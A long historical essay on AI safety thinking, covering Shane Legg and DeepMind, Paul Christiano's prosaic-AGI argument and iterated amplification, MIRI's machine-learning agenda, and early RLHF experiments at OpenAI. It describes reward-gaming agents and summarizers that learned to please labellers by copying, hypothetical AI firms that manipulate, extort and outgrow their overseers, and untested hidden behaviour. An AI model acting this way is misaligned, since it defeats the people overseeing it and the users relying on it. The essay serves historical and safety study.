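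Legg listed neural networks among a dozen techniques that might suddenly advance, but he did not yet favour them over other routes. He also considered simulating a brain and breeding intelligent agents by artificial evolution. In Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, he named both advanced neural network architectures and the safety of advanced AI among his interests at the time.

After his doctorate, Legg took a research post at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Foresight Institute's *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design?* quoted a blog post of his in December 2009. He wrote that learning how much was already known about the brain had been one of his big influences that year, but he did not expect neuroscientists to explain the cortex in time to be useful. *Another Prediction for Human Level AI* (2009) quotes his guess, from the same post, that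 within ten years "deep belief networks" and similar methods would be powerful enough to serve as the cortex in an AGI. A deep belief network is a neural network whose layers learn one after another, each modelling the patterns in the layer below.

Legg's new picture still followed the outline of AIXI, an ideal agent that consists of a predictor and a rule for using predictions to obtain reward. He had only replaced parts that no computer could run. Neural networks would make the predictions, and reinforcement learning would choose the actions.

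Hassabis, whose doctorate (also at University College London) was on memory and imagination, looked to neuroscience for particular mechanisms that engineers might copy. DeepMind's early Atari player, for example, stored its past experiences and trained on random samples of them, a technique that Hassabis and colleagues later compared with the way the hippocampus replays memories. Legg had started from a definition of intelligence and a forecast based on hardware, and he expected progress to come mostly from general learning methods. The two agreed that AGI would combine neural networks with reinforcement learning, but Hassabis expected to need more separate inventions, in keeping with DeepMind's weak scaling view.

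### The Halloween scenario and the case for several teams

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk in London called "Machine Super Intelligence". The announcement, *Machine Super Intelligence 31st October* (2009), listed as topics AIXI, a version of it that a computer could run, lessons from the brain, and whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports that about fifty people came.

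The runnable version, MC-AIXI, had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a basic form of Pac-Man without any built-in strategy. Legg then moved on to neural networks and the brain. His final slide described what he called the Halloween Scenario, in which three things would be true by the early 2020s:

- desktop computers would perform 10^15 operations per second
- researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks
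- neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward

Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI. Those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop, and nobody would have a practical theory of how to make the AGI safe. Wood, who organized such talks and wrote this one up two days later, spelled out the danger that superintelligence might appear suddenly when someone moved an almost human-level program to a supercomputer.

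Legg was roughly right about the hardware, since the first supercomputer to pass 10^18 operations per second on the standard test came into service in 2022. He was also right that there would be no agreed theory of safety. But the systems that attracted the money were large language models, which their designers had not modelled closely on the brain.

Two months before the talk, Legg had criticized the Singularity Institute's plan for avoiding such an outcome. As he understood it, the institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct design, could be safe. He expected this plan to fail and called it "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" in a post that *2009 Shane Legg Funding Safe AGI* reproduces in part. He preferred a parent organization that would work like a venture capital firm, funding several promising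 teams and dropping those that made no progress, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organization would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

The plan avoids the risk that the safest design never works. But it leaves most of the safety work until late, and it depends on someone noticing the right moment and being able to slow the leading team down. If progress were as abrupt as Wood's reading of the Halloween Scenario suggests, there might be little time between a promising program and a dangerous one. The parent organization would also have no control over teams it did not fund.

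### Legg's answers in 2011

In 2011 Legg answered a set of questions that a LessWrong contributor was emailing to AI experts. He expected the people who understood a human-level system to scale it up well beyond human level before it began to improve itself. He thought further progress might then be very fast, or might be impossible because each gain in intelligence took ever more computing power, and wrote, "We just don't know."

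When Legg was asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building AGI, he described a chicken-and-egg problem. He thought some theoretical questions were already worth studying, but that nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. This is the main argument for doing safety work on actual systems, and Legg made it despite his training in highly abstract theory. One reply is that researchers could understand a class of possible designs and check that it was safe before building anything.

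In 2011, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. He had been more confident in his December 2009 blog post, *Tick, Tock, Tick, Tock… BING*, where he put the most likely date at 2025 and the average at 2028, with a 90% chance that it would fall between 2018 and 2036. If the remaining 10% was split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave only a 5% chance of a date after 2036, whereas in 2011 he gave a 10% chance of one after 2050.

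He added on his blog at the end of 2011 that he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came fairly close in 2022, about two and a half years late. It was a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm, but it lacked hearing.

Legg was much less precise about danger. He put the chance that human-level AI would cause human extinction within about a year of its development at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and thought nobody had a good estimate. He considered deliberate or prolonged suffering unlikely, since a machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do so efficiently. He still ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind.

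Legg wanted far more money spent on the problem, but he thought the main obstacle was cultural. He expected serious study of the risks to stay on the fringe until researchers believed AGI would arrive in their lifetimes. He also feared that by the time they did worry, companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

### Founding, investors and the ethics board

Legg met Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Suleyman, with Legg as chief scientist. Their stated plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve humanity's other problems. DeepMind resembled one of the competing teams in Legg's blog post more than the parent organization that was supposed to supervise them.

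Some of DeepMind's first investors already worried about AI. Legg and Hassabis approached Peter Thiel, a major donor to the Singularity Institute, around the institute's 2010 conference, and his firm Founders Fund invested early. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and another donor to the institute, also invested, partly to have some influence over safety. Elon Musk said he invested to keep an eye on the technology. Thiel and Tallinn were therefore funding both the institute's theory-first safety work and a company that would train neural networks.

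Legg had said on LessWrong that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it learned between them. DeepMind's first well-known system, described in December 2013, learned seven Atari games from screen pixels. It met only half of his condition because it had to learn each game from scratch.

Google bought the company the following month for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. In the deal, the founders secured an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology and a promise that it would not go to the military. They evidently thought that a company's good intentions were not enough. But the board had little visible effect. Google did not publish its members' names, and the only meeting that reporters have described is one Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015. After the sale, Legg turned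 down a follow-up interview for LessWrong because the company was not talking to the media. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating with Google for more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without it.

### Safety inside DeepMind

Legg led the company's work on technical safety, the research on making powerful systems do what their creators intend. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* that by then Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed "somewhat sidelined". According to Ngo, Legg had recently founded two teams, one for AGI safety and a secretive one for AGI itself, which some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team". Both had trouble recruiting because they took AGI more seriously than most of DeepMind did. The safety team mainly hired people without conventional machine-learning backgrounds, and the AGI team consisted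 mostly of engineers.

Ngo was a junior member of the safety team and now thinks that such work greatly sped up AI, so he is not a neutral observer. His account of Legg's formal position is also hard to reconcile with Legg being powerless, since a chief scientist who could set up two teams had some influence. But Ngo knew the safety team's standing first-hand, and the recruiting trouble he describes is more concrete evidence of weakness than his impression of Legg.

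The AGI team trained agents to control bodies in simulated worlds. For a while it worked on a huge world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat each other, in the hope that intelligence would develop as it had in evolution. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. Legg had described a similar approach in his thesis, which was to give agents virtual bodies and breed the most intelligent, starting in very simple environments and adding harder ones. Ngo remembers Legg being sympathetic to forecasts based on scale, but the team Legg founded was not relying on larger language models.

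DeepMind began working seriously on language models after Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which Ngo quotes, Irving warned his new colleagues that they were already behind in a race. Hassabis thought that language had limited value to a system with no experience of the physical world. Irving replied that human writing already contains what people have learned from that world.

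In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Hassabis had expected it to fail because the method "seemed too easy", but it worked, and Ngo considers it important to the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. The safety staff had changed the company's direction by helping it build more capable systems.

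Legg became chief AGI scientist in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain laboratory. He told TIME that year that he saw a 70% chance of solving the technical safety problem by 2028, and that the solution might look quite obvious in hindsight. He thought later research had dealt with many of the difficulties early writers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not taken this into account. By then about a quarter of DeepMind's employees had joined an internal AGI discussion group he had started.

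### Legg's latest forecast

Legg's predicted date has hardly changed. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. To qualify, it would have to pass a broad set of tests, and then human teams with full access to the system would have to search for months without finding anything it could not do. Full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would take another three to six years. In 2011 he had called "human level" a rather vague term, so the date has hardly changed partly because he has since defined a fairly modest version of the milestone.

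Hassabis, long the more cautious of the two, now expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He seems to mean something closer to Legg's full AGI, since he proposes an "Einstein Test" for it, and that would make his forecast bolder than Legg's.

In September 2026 the two men and James Manyika, a Google executive, became directors of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and has Legg as managing editor. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute's launch essay lists the possible loss of control over self-improving systems among its concerns. Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived and that AI's capabilities must not advance faster than the means of controlling it. He called Amodei's proposal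 to slow, but not pause, the release of the most advanced models "worth considering".

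## Paul Christiano's case for preparing for AI built with existing methods

In 2011 Legg said that nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed getting around this problem by assuming that the machine would work much like the systems researchers already had. Christiano had posted on LessWrong since 2010 and had written papers on the theory of ideal agents. He took a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue what people want it to pursue.

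### The argument of November 2016

Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that could replicate human behaviour, built without anyone discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Its builders would still learn which known method worked and how to tune it.

Christiano saw a more than 10% chance that prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built with existing methods, was possible. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and he concluded from AI's recent history that learning with plenty of computing power does surprisingly well, much the same lesson Sutton later drew in *The Bitter Lesson*. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years.

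Christiano argued for preparing in case existing methods were enough to build AGI, without predicting that scaling them would be. Someone who thought it 85% likely that AGI would need new ideas could still accept the rest of his argument.

His next premise was that nobody would know how to align such a system. He expected its builders to use reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate, such as profit. But nobody can write a formula for what people really want. He imagined companies run entirely by software and trained to maximize profit. They would make cheaper widgets, but also influence governments and manipulate or extort their rivals. Their owners and the law could keep them in check while they were weak, and people would probably benefit. But nobody would have a way to make them serve human interests once they were stronger than both their owners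 and the law.

People could agree not to let powerful systems act on their own. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few cheats might quickly overtake everyone else. Christiano's case for danger was much milder than Yudkowsky's. He thought humanity would probably cope, but he objected to "a significant risk of trouble" in one of the few situations that could do permanent damage.

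Christiano also argued that people could build prosaic AGI without learning how to align it. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might become superhuman with enough computing power and adjustment, but nobody could write code for any of the leading alignment proposals. Since prosaic AGI is by definition built without new insights, it could arrive before anyone knew how to implement those proposals. Having the system to experiment on might make alignment research several times more efficient, but it would not supply the missing ideas.

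This was his answer to people who thought useful work had to wait until the design was known. He added that even if the right safety method depended entirely on some unknown detail, researchers could work on the most likely version of that detail. If that version had a 25% chance of being correct, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as productive. The calculation assumes that researchers can list the possibilities, which is reasonable for variations on known methods but not for a design nobody has thought of.

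### Why an unlikely case could deserve most of the work

Christiano wanted prosaic AGI to be the largest focus of alignment research, despite claiming only that it had a reasonable chance of happening. An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how that can make sense. Suppose prosaic AGI has a 20% chance and something else has 80%, and that a year of a researcher's work does ten times as much good if it is aimed at prosaic AGI and prosaic AGI is what arrives. Then the expected benefits are

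0.2 × 10 = 2.0 for research on prosaic AGI

0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for research on the alternative

The tenfold advantage carries the result. Anything less than fourfold would favour the alternative.

Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work might matter ten times more if AI arrived within fifteen years than if it arrived later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. That factor of ten compares early AGI with late AGI, whether prosaic or not. If half the prosaic cases and a quarter of the others are early, the average benefits are 5.5 and 3.25. The totals become 1.1 for prosaic AGI and 2.6 for the alternative, so the comparison favors the alternative.

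His case then depends on another of his arguments, that work on prosaic AGI would not be wasted because any AGI would probably use many of the same techniques. In the second version of the example, if research on the alternative were useless for prosaic AGI, work on prosaic AGI would have to keep nearly 60% of its value in the other cases to be worth as much. It could plausibly do so for problems such as supervising a system smarter than its supervisor, which would arise with almost any design.

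### Whether anyone could align such a system

MIRI doubted that the work could succeed. In a 2016 fundraising appeal, it said that people could align only a small fraction of the possible designs for smarter-than-human systems. It thought developers were unlikely to arrive at one of those designs without methods more principled than the machine learning of the time.

Christiano replied that this was a claim about every possible solution, and that such claims are very hard to get right. He had seen no argument that was close to rigorous enough. If the problem was hopeless, he wanted to know, because strong evidence of that might persuade AI researchers to change their approach or coordinate to avoid disaster.

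Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, doubted that research would ever give such a clear verdict. He argued that aligned designs almost certainly exist, so there is no fundamental barrier to find, but that they would take more time and money to build than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons. Christiano still expected research to produce either a general way to turn a capable system into an aligned one, or a particular design and an argument that nobody could align it. Neither has appeared, which so far favours Dai's view.

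### Iterated amplification

The method Christiano went on to develop tries to build a trustworthy system out of slightly weaker trustworthy ones. It has four steps:

1. Start with a person, H, and a simple AI assistant, A[0], that is safe to use.
2. Give H many copies of A[0]. H splits a hard question into easier ones, passes them to the copies and combines the answers. This is amplification: the team is slow but can do more than H or A[0] alone.
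3. Train a new system, A[1], to do what the team does, only faster and more cheaply. This is distillation.
4. Give H many copies of A[1] and repeat.

In symbols, A[*n*+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[*n*])).

Christiano compared this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo searches through possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network would choose by itself. The network then learns to predict the results of the search, so the next search uses a stronger network.

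In Go, the final result shows whether the program has improved. Most questions people would want to ask a superhuman AI have no such score, so the method relies on each system being as trustworthy as the one before. The overseer is always the amplified team, which should be a little more capable than the system it is training. The team needs to check only a small sample of decisions, so it could spend a day on one that the AI made in a second.

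### Yudkowsky's criticism of amplification

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long criticism, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of well-meaning parts might not be well-meaning itself. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's example of a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for manipulating symbols, so that the room he sits in can hold a conversation in Chinese. The man has no influence over what the room says. Yudkowsky argued that many assistants who each saw a tiny piece of a problem could similarly end up running a program that none of them understood, and their good intentions would have no effect on it.

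He asked how assistants that each worked for one day, long enough to learn algebra but nothing harder, would invent an advanced method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. If they did so by operating a smarter program they didn't understand, that program's safety would be a new and unsolved problem.

Christiano agreed that combining good assistants does not guarantee a good system. He claimed that systems go wrong because some process inside them is optimizing for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with assistants that contained no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. Whether the resulting system would be capable depended on how far people can break intellectual work into small pieces, which he proposed to find out by experiment.

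Yudkowsky also attacked the idea of training a system to imitate people. He granted that a perfect copy of a decent person would be as safe as that person, and he found this the most interesting idea in the scheme. But he argued that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them, just as playing Go indistinguishably from a past master is harder than beating him. A system able to copy a person exactly would already be dangerously intelligent. An imperfect copy might hide behaviour that no test had looked for. For example, a test can confirm that a program solves Rubik's cubes, but it can't rule out that the program also secretly sends phone signals from the computer's memory.

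Christiano also expected imitation to be imperfect. He planned to give the overseer insight into the weaker system's reasoning and to develop ways to find the situations where a system would behave worst. He called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. But he thought any other approach would face most of the same difficulties, and to him, working on MIRI's abstract questions looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties".

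Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. Even so, he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

After GPT-3, Christiano argued that language models had made Yudkowsky look too pessimistic. He said rough imitations of people were on course to do useful work and show a common-sense grasp of what people care about long before they were dangerous. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director when Yudkowsky wrote his criticism, conceded a little but thought that good behaviour in weak systems was little evidence of how powerful ones would behave. Christiano has the stronger argument about imitation. But language models do not settle the objection about combining parts, because they learn mostly from human text and not from ever larger teams of their predecessors.

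Amplification itself has had little testing. Ngo says in *What just happened?* that he knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on this kind of oversight, and that neither got very far. He broadly agrees with Yudkowsky that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the assistants.

### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

By August 2016, three months before Christiano's essay, MIRI had a research agenda for AI systems similar to those that already existed, which Yudkowsky wrote with three others. Jessica Taylor, who led the work, explained its three assumptions in a talk reproduced in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*: AGI would probably rely on something like deep learning, it might arrive within a couple of decades, and it would be wise to build systems for limited tasks such as curing cancer. She was not confident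 of all three, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. This was much the same conditional bet as Christiano's, and conversations with him had inspired some of the agenda's topics.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked how to build systems that would

- notice when their training examples leave the right answer open
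- imitate people reliably at difficult tasks
- help an overseer to judge their actions
- pursue goals about the world and not about their own sensor readings
- form concepts that exclude strange borderline cases
- avoid side effects
- stop once they had done a job well enough
- have no incentive to deceive people or compete for resources

They illustrated the first problem with a well-known story about a network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because the Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy ones. A safer system would have detected that it had never been shown a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and asked for guidance.

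Taylor's talk described a method for this, called "knows what it knows" learning. The program keeps every model that fits the examples so far. When a new case arrives, it compares the models' answers, and if they differ by more than a set margin, it asks a person and discards the models that were wrong. With high probability, it never makes a serious mistake and does not ask too often. But this guarantee holds only if the candidate models are few or very simple, and if one of them is correct. A large neural network meets neither condition, so the agenda still needed much more work.

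Work on the agenda lasted about a year. In April 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now expected AGI sooner, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human players without any conceptual breakthrough. They also thought it more likely that AGI would resemble current machine learning. By July, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, who had both helped write the agenda, had left. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explained that the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research, and that the people doing it had moved on to other projects on good terms.

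MIRI had enough money to continue its work on machine learning, having raised $5.8 million that year and spent less than $2.1 million. It reduced that work just as it became more confident that AGI would look like machine learning. It still considered the problems highly important but saw better prospects elsewhere. Because the organization was so small, the loss of two researchers may have mattered as much as any judgement about the field.

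### Replacing neural networks or understanding them

MIRI, by contrast, was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Soares (2018) described this research, most of which MIRI kept private, in *2018 update our new research directions*. The new methods would be transparent from the start, though he did not expect them to classify pictures of cats soon. He thought that even if current systems became much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would still be "too opaque to align in practice".

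Soares accepted that people could reach AGI without understanding it. Evolution had produced human intelligence that way, but humans use birth control even though evolution selected their ancestors for having descendants. He and Christiano therefore agreed that prosaic AGI was possible and dangerous, but disagreed about what to do. Christiano thought giving up large-scale machine learning would be a very serious handicap, like trying to beat Google to AGI without its main tool.

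Ngo thinks researchers might use a deeper understanding of intelligence to align a neural network that others had built without that understanding. He says both sides overlooked this possibility and treated such understanding as useful mainly for building an aligned AGI from scratch. He blames some of the confusion on the phrase "prosaic AI alignment". Christiano meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but readers could think the alignment methods had to be prosaic too.

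Taylor had made a similar suggestion around the start of 2017, that theorists might discover general rules of good reasoning and Christiano's method could then distil them into a competitive neural network. Soares also hoped to pass on MIRI's insights to whoever built AGI. But he doubted that they would help with a system as opaque as a neural network, and Ngo's proposal would work only if they did.

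## Scaling language models as safety work at OpenAI

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and started with the simplest part of his plan, training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Amplification would also need this, because it too has to learn from an overseer whose time is scarce. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this training would take far too much human effort.

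### The 2017 experiment on human preferences

Nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward in a task such as scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to infer the reward from people's choices between short video clips. Amodei and Legg were co-authors, so the paper involved three of the four best-known researchers who both worried about AI risk and backed neural networks. Christiano had considered simulating the human feedback with a program, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

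The method repeats four steps:

1. An agent acts in a video game or a simulated world.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, adjusts its weights to fit the person's choices.
4. The agent trains to earn more predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

The predictor gives each moment of a clip a score. If the scores add up to *R*₁ for the first clip and *R*₂ for the second, the model of the person's choice is

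P(first clip preferred) = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

With totals of 3 and 2, the probability that the person picks the first clip is 0.73. If the person picks the second clip anyway, training lowers *R*₁ and raises *R*₂. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The contractors giving feedback typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and between half an hour and five hours per task. They judged less than 1% of what the agents did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that received the true reward.

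Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward existed, using 900 comparisons in under an hour.

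When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents exploited gaps in what the predictor had learned. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on endlessly. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes. The method also requires people to recognize good behaviour, which they may be unable to do once a system is smarter than they are.

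### From video games to GPT-2

In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who would soon build GPT-1 with Sutskever, helped Christiano try the method on an older type of language model. The results were not good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then, more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important place to study the problem. In 2018 he started a larger team, which worked in parallel with the people building GPT-2.

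The two efforts met in an experiment by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Amodei, Christiano, Irving and Radford were all co-authors. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest. People picked the best of four pieces of text, a reward model learned from their choices, and GPT-2 then trained to maximize

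*R* = *r* − β × log(π/ρ)

where *r* is the predicted reward, π is the probability that the model now gives the text, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Text that has become ten times more likely than before costs the model 2.3β. Without the penalty, the model would drift into incoherent text that happened to score well.

Training the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style took only 5,000 comparisons, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarizing took 60,000 comparisons, and the models became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article. The paid labellers liked these summaries better than ones people had written, but no better than the article's first three sentences. The labellers may have been using copying as a quick sign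 of accuracy. On one summarizing task, the researchers and the labellers chose the same option out of four only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The models had learned to please the labellers, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. AI-risk theorists had long worried about this kind of gap, and this was a measurable example of it in a fairly small model.

### Four arguments for larger models

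In a filmed conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei said that "the whole reason for scaling these models up" was that they weren't smart enough for RLHF. Another co-founder said that Amodei's safety team at OpenAI did the scaling work partly because forecasts of AI progress would make people take safety seriously.

"The whole reason" is probably an exaggeration. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Amodei said the group behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 believed that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without limit, and that models would also need something besides scale. There were at least four arguments for combining the two ideas.

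**Safety methods need capable models.** People giving feedback can only choose among the answers a model produces, so their feedback teaches little to a model that never produces a good one. Irving told Mallaby that his colleagues struggled to get language models to follow instructions until they decided to "just make the language models stronger".

But this argument justifies only a model large enough for the next experiment, and it can be repeated for every experiment after that. The 2019 study used a model with 774 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 226 times as many. More ambitious methods did need larger models. Christiano had expected debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to give interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He writes in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. His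 error is evidence that size mattered, but also that safety researchers could have worked on methods suited to small models while waiting for others to build larger ones. Christiano considers this the most compelling argument that his work did little good.

**People express their values in language.** In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Several of Anthropic's co-founders had worried that a powerful AI might not understand human values, or even be able to communicate with people. A language model would have to pick up much unstated human knowledge.

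A system can understand what people value without caring about it, though. Bostrom's point about intelligence and goals applies even to a machine that could write a perfect essay on ethics. Knowing human values is still useful, since nobody can train a system to respect a value it can't represent. That is a reason to work on language rather than games or robots, but it gives little reason to hurry.

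One argument for scaling was that a careful group should be ahead. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei expected a larger model to be more dangerous than GPT-2, and concluded that OpenAI should build it as fast as possible but not release it immediately. The lead would give OpenAI time to make the model safe. According to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

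A lead gives a developer more time only if rivals don't speed up in response. Christiano doubted that it would give much. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast interview he gave while at OpenAI, he predicted that the first developers of advanced AI would have little "breathing room" because other systems would be almost as good as theirs. He thought competition was, in some sense, the only reason there was a problem.

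Researchers who had argued for OpenAI to take the lead later left the company. Irving went to DeepMind and urged his new colleagues to catch up, and by 2021 Amodei and several others who had led GPT-3's training had left to found Anthropic. Ngo credits Anthropic with holding back its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but this restraint didn't prevent the boom that ChatGPT started.

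**Progress now prevents a sudden jump later.** Suppose dangerous AI would take 1,000 times as much compute as today's largest training run. If laboratories increase their runs tenfold every two years, they will get there in six years and can study increasingly capable systems on the way. If they keep their runs the same size for six years while chips become cheaper and more plentiful, someone might then make the thousandfold jump at once. Researchers call the unused computing capacity an overhang.

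Christiano used this argument to defend both RLHF and scaling. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he wants that period to last as long as possible. He would much rather the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to speed up.

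Ngo mainly objects that people who accelerate one input to AI always assume some other input will stay scarce. One person speeds up algorithms and trusts that chips will be the bottleneck, while someone else speeds up investment, which pays for more chips. Ngo recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would reduce the overhang. Ngo stopped believing him after hearing about Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

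One commenter on *What just happened?* replied that the argument is about how fast AI improves after it reaches a given level, not when it reaches that level. If AI gets there earlier, fewer chips exist, so progress from there is slower, even if AI systems are by then improving their own software. Another commenter answered that this self-improvement now looks likely to coincide with the fastest growth in hardware, which would make the earlier acceleration about as badly timed as possible. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems and defends much of the research that Ngo attacks, also finds the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

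Christiano and Altman made their statements after GPT-3. The statements show how people later defended faster progress, but they are weak evidence of why OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### Who wanted to scale up

GPT-1 was mainly Radford and Sutskever's project, and safety had little to do with it. Amodei then pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, at a time when a few dozen counted as a lot. Hao reports that many colleagues doubted it would work, and that some wanted to scale more gradually. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* cites the scaling laws as part of the team's justification for training GPT-3. Sutskever and Altman backed the plan, and Irving supported scaling as a way to help safety research.

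Accounts of Christiano's position conflict. Writing about the expansion of GPT-2 in *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby says that "the aggressive scaling favored by Amodei, Irving, and Christiano" set off a race. Christiano told Ngo that he did not support the scaling. Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company, but Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there.

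Christiano's denial is plausible and fits his long-held view that competition was the root of the problem, though he has the most reason to make it. Mallaby may have inferred that Christiano supported scaling from his work on RLHF, which Christiano certainly wanted to apply to language models. Christiano took over Irving's team when Irving left. He also acknowledges some involvement in OpenAI's early language-model training, so he was not a complete outsider to the scale-up.

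### The dispute over whether safety researchers sped up AI

Hao and Mallaby both conclude that safety arguments at OpenAI backfired. Hao also rejects the idea that someone else would soon have built enormous language models anyway. In her view, the race to build them could have started only at OpenAI, with its billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo agrees that the arguments backfired but thinks Hao underestimates how quickly computing was getting cheaper, which would have made large models affordable for other companies.

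Ngo, who worked at OpenAI from 2021, says safety research led directly to ChatGPT. The RLHF papers led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Meanwhile, several safety-minded researchers worked on WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web, because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A former colleague described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo is more confident that people deceived themselves about why they were speeding up AI than that speeding it up was bad for the world.

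Christiano defends this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that researchers have to implement a basic method before they can learn where it fails. He also thinks RLHF made little commercial difference, because others would have developed it before long and training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He guesses that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

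Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a good deal, and that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use. Their disagreement proved smaller than it had sounded once they clarified what they were counting. Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen.

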